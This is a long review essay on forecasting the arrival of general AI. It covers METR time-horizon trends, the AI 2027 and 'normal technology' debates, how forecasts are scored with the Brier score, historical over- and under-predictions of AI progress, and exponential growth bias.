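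Less than three months later, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised the group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They now think a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's whole human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

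Lifland and colleagues got these dates by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matched METR's finding. Half of those produced a superhuman researcher by February 2027. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match an earlier, smaller speed-up in May, and simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A model that gave its key observation less than a 4% chance probably has something wrong with it. Keeping only the few runs that matched doesn't fix the fault, which Lifland and colleagues partly recognise by listing possible explanations.

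Inferring general AI from automated research is a separate step. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's finding is not evidence about this second step, because people who expect general AI to take a long time usually think the obstacle lies outside AI research. For example, AI may need data from other fields that faster research can't produce. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the evidence strong for the early automation of AI research, but only moderately strong for progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

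### What counts as human level

Jurkovic's 1.5 months and Lifland's 10 years were both educated guesses. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead bases the standard on human results. METR's paid testers also fail more often as tasks get longer. A curve fitted to their results gives them a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones. An AI with a 50% success rate on month-long tasks would therefore be far better than METR's testers.

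The alternative measure is the longest task on which AI is still more reliable than the testers. AI has a higher success rate on short tasks, but its success rate falls more steeply. In METR's formula, where α is the general level of success and β is how steeply it falls, the two curves cross at a task length of t minutes, with

log₂ t = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

Suppose the numerator of this fraction is 2. If the slopes differ by 0.2, the curves cross at 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. If the difference shrinks to 0.1, they cross at 2²⁰ minutes, or almost nine working years. When the difference reaches zero, AI is more reliable at every task length. This is a better reason for superexponential growth than those in AI 2027, because an infinite crossing point means only that AI has overtaken the testers.

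On this measure, time horizons had doubled every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8, and the projected date for a one-month horizon moved from November 2030 to December 2026. But METR says its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and the human curve extends far beyond the task lengths anyone tested. Claude Opus 4.5 had also roughly matched the testers' slope by the end of 2025, yet AI companies didn't replace their engineers with it. Beating METR's testers at software tasks is therefore too low a standard for general AI.

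Software standards cannot settle what general AI means, and the forecast date shifts by decades depending on the definition. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Another definition scores AI on ten areas of human cognition, from reasoning to memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but two scores are very little data, and the remaining 43 percentage points may be the hardest to gain. The systems were especially weak at long-term memory, a problem that developers might solve with a single discovery or might not solve for years.

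### From checkable tasks to messy work

Most jobs lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates how much this matters within software. Time horizons seem to be about 20 times as long on tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, where the writer had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's own work, they are a half to a third as long as on METR's. A one-week time horizon on METR's tasks would then imply about five months on easily checked work but only about two days on ordinary company work.

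With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant gap of two or three times would only delay the forecast by four to six months. Redwood Research doesn't see this gap growing quickly. But if the doubling time on ordinary work were seven months, a gap of 2.5 times would widen to about 24 times within two years, and a forecaster who applied a fixed delay would be badly wrong. It is therefore more important to know how fast AI is improving at messy work than how good it is now.

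That speed is even less clear outside software, where success is often vague or slow to confirm. Two forecasters can therefore agree about a benchmark and still disagree about general AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the start-up Mechanize, who differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about general AI.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: benchmarks will saturate without general AI, the fast growth since 2024 is temporary, or general AI will arrive in the late 2020s. Sceptics who reject the early dates should therefore be able to say whether they expect the trend to slow or to continue without producing general AI. No slowdown is visible so far, so they now depend more on the argument that benchmarks don't capture general ability.

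### From capability to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between new AI methods, products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each moves at its own speed. They also call electricity a normal technology, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

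Electricity is an example of the delay. According to Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around small electric motors before they gained much.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, for instance, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals tried it. They also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In one 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

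More recent evidence supports part of their argument. A study of coding agents, reported by Ars Technica and summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that companies produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. A forecaster who extrapolated the amount of code would have overestimated what customers received.

The trend forecasters have two good replies. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025), Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project argued that people already use AI at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. Revenue data partly support them. Their August update reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a rise that takes about a year at the current rate. Customers are paying for better AI almost as soon as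 it appears, though their payments don't show how much they gain from it.

The other reply is that AI 2027 doesn't depend on hospitals or law firms adopting AI. Its feedback loop requires only that an AI company use its own systems for research, and such a company has the staff and motive to do so, with few outside rules to slow it down. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay the economic effects of AI but not the arrival of very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also requires experiments and contact with the outside world, which limit how fast AI can improve by itself.

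In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), members of both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong general AI, and that strong general AI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether that will happen soon, rather than how quickly organizations such as hospitals buy software. Delays in adoption still matter when planning for unemployment, but they can't be relied on to protect against dangerous AI inside a laboratory.

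### What the field says is missing

As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different things. But that explains only some of the disagreement, since according to the review, people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, still often reach very different conclusions.

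The review, which was mostly drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, also criticises the field's evidence. Benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and outsiders cannot continuously track what the newest systems can do. Few independent researchers test the influential forecasting models as climate scientists or economists would test theirs, so it took an anonymous blogger to find that part of AI 2027's published analysis was never used in its simulation.

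Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence, as Sarma and colleagues argue, but these methods aren't very independent, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all react to the same new AI systems. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several prominent forecasters revised their views in November 2026 after the same METR report. If that report is wrong, many of the new forecasts will be wrong too.

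An older analysis cited in the review found, from little data, that forecasters tended to put general AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. Many forecasts no longer follow that pattern, because their predicted dates are moving earlier. This shift doesn't make them accurate, and hardly any forecast of general AI with a definition clear enough to score has reached its date. Even forecasters with excellent records on other questions therefore have almost no record on this one.

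## Checking forecasts against what happened

Forecasters have almost no track record on general AI itself, but many smaller predictions about AI have come due. Forecasters have erred in both directions. In the 1960s, leading researchers were too optimistic, expecting machines to match people within about 20 years. Most forecasts of AI capability that came due between 2022 and 2026 were too low.

### What makes a forecast scorable

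A forecast can be scored only if it gives a measure, a date, a probability and a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would pass for a person 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. His forecast lacked only a probability that this would happen. Most public predictions about AI are vaguer. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* had to define the phrase more precisely before putting the chance at about 6%.

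A forecast's score can depend on the rule for resolving the question. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one by 2027, 2030 or 2040, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The forecasting site Metaculus, in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), instead requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

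In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Claude's contribution easily counts as substantial assistance. But Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so the proof probably doesn't meet Metaculus's rule, even once a journal publishes it. Two people who predicted exactly this event could therefore get opposite scores if one forecast required only substantial assistance and the other used Metaculus's rule.

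### The Brier score

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

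Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance but reports a probability q. The expected score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

which is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 100% to sound confident would raise it to 0.30.

The worked example uses a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to the results AI later achieved on four tests. The scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no question.

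| What AI was tested on | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *0.82* | *24.6%* | *0.58* |

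Both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% every time. That comparison is a little unfair, because all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

### Early predictions that were too high

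In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997. Simon wrote in a 1965 book that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Simon's 1965 forecast had a date and a fairly clear standard, so we can say it had failed by 1985. Minsky's 1967 forecast is harder to judge because people can argue about what "substantially" means.

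The finding that general AI is always 15 to 25 years away comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*. They analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Experts' predictions often differed by 50 years, so most of the experts had to be wrong regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

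Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. It didn't hold up, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The database has weaknesses. Armstrong turned vague statements into single dates by himself, and people who publish predictions may be more excited than their colleagues. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s suggests that most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. A 2012 prediction of "16 to 25 years" meant a date between 2028 and 2037, which many forecasters now find plausible.

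Armstrong and Sotala's explanation is more convincing than the pattern itself. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast general AI never get such quick feedback.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to predict scores on four AI benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems on the MATH benchmark. The contest's professional forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for 30 June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025. On MMLU, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tests whether AI can recognise images altered to fool it.

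Researchers published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Much of the error was therefore due to luck, but the forecasters had also given almost no chance to such a jump. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to a separate team, which he chose for its good record. That team had put only about a 25% chance on a score above 50.3% by 2026.

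Steinhardt's next forecasts, for June 2023, were good. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The contest's forecasters did well on MATH this time but were again far too low on MMLU. Two questions are too few to prove skill, but Steinhardt had reviewed the first year's errors before making the new forecasts, so the result is consistent with the idea that feedback helps.

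### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and later joined METR, published forecasts for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The best time horizon on METR's software tasks was then just under five hours. METR's long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

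Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the software forecasts "already feel much too conservative" and gave a new guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

In November, the reported figure on METR's enlarged set of tasks was about 40 hours, or a working week. If the old and new tasks are comparable, this is well above the January median of 24 hours but only at the upper edge of the January range. At a doubling time of 110 days, the January median was less than three months behind the reported figure, while Cotra's corrected forecast of 100 hours would be almost five months ahead of it. The correction may therefore turn out to be further off than the original forecast.

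Cotra also listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. AI had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, and could probably write a cheap visual novel. It looked close to making a coherent four-minute video, but it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Planning a wedding, one of the harder tasks, was still far off.

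The remaining doubt was about mathematics, where Cotra had given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper that a top journal could publish. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers objected that it couldn't explain its results well enough to write such a paper. A clearer resolution rule would have specified whether the proof or the writing counted.

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Even so, if AI can do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year, the probabilities will have been exactly right on average. The Brier score would then be 0.16, which is the average of 0.04 for each of the eight tasks that went as expected and 0.64 for each of the two that didn't.

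### Exponential growth bias

One reason forecasts are too low is exponential growth bias, the tendency to project exponential growth as something closer to a straight line. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and asked what it would be five years later. The index was growing about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer was about 22,000. Adding the latest increase each year would give 613. In these experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

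The bias also costs people money. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $1,200 in 12 equal monthly instalments pays an annual interest rate of about 35%, because the amount owed falls each month. Many people would call it 20%. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between households.

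In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans about the growth of COVID-19 in the United States. Their *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth* (2020) reports that respondents saw the growth as roughly linear. Telling them to avoid this mistake raised their estimates and their support for social distancing. This conflicts with the 1975 result, so it is unclear how much a warning helps.

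People who forecast AI for a living may be less prone to the bias, but they aren't immune. In a review of recent forecasts, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to not having fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. (This holds only for low scores, since no score can double from 60%.)

A panel of experts and superforecasters made what looks like the same mistake in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. At that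 rate, the time horizon would reach 8 hours by autumn 2027. Even linear growth from the same forecast would reach 8 hours in 2028, which was the superforecasters' median date and earlier than the experts'. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

Bias can't be the whole explanation. A forecaster might have a good reason to expect a slowdown, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Todd forecast growth midway between the faster and slower trends, which was reasonable at the time but turned out too low.

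### How people can expect both too much and too little

Exponential growth bias seems to contradict the hype cycle, in which people expect too much, but the two can coexist partly because different people make each mistake. Todd estimates that the leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only slightly. Events they predicted would take six months took 6 to 18. The general public and superforecasters underestimated progress most. The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later 75%.

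One person can also make both mistakes about the same technology. Suppose a measure doubles every year, and an investor correctly expects it to grow 32-fold in five years but assumes it will grow by the same amount each year. The investor expects 7.2 times the starting level after one year and 19.6 times after three, but the actual levels are 2 and 8 times. The technology is on schedule, but it looks like a failure until year 5. If the investor keeps extending the straight line, the forecast then becomes too low. For year 10 it is 63 times the starting level, while the actual level is 1,024 times.

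This would produce both halves of Amara's law. It requires someone to supply a correct and dramatic picture of the future, which promoters of a technology may do without knowing how it will come about. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but anyone with forecasts from the same people for several dates could do so.

Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated by a factor of 60 how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They were closer than superforecasters on AI but further off on climate technology, perhaps because they were more optimistic about technology in general.

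### Which forecasts did well

One-year forecasts of measured trends have been the most reliable. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, many of whom expected general AI soon, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table shows some of their median answers, as Epoch AI reported them.

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
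| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of capability were fairly close, though some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% at once. The forecasts of social effects were less accurate, with some too high and others too low. About 40% of the shortfall in the revenue forecast came from an out-of-date starting figure. Applying the median forecaster's growth factor to the true figure at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given a forecast of $22 billion.

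Revenue has kept beating forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But a forecast of no change can easily be right for a few years, so it is weak evidence that the forecaster would notice the change coming.

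Capability forecasts became less accurate in 2026 as progress sped up. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030 on the hard version of the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd puts the best score on that test at 53% by the end of 2025.

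Milestones that depend on a discovery were even harder to forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, and progress that needs a new insight. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

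Simple rules are a useful standard for judging all of these forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extends the current trend, or even one that predicts no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities and unlikely disasters, and predicting no change would have failed badly on AI benchmarks. Still, a forecaster who departs from the trend should be able to explain why.

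Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on a forecasting test. That is impressive, but superforecasters are a poor standard to match when forecasting AI progress itself.

A good short-range record is also a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts are right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with people's estimates of the risk of human extinction. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later. Long-range forecasts can also change for reasons other than evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a survey question can shift the median date by 10 to 15 years even if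 the definition stays the same.

One question in the tournament will directly test forecasts of general AI. It is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, so the outcome depends on his judgement rather than on a disputed definition. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01, and the result will barely distinguish the two groups.
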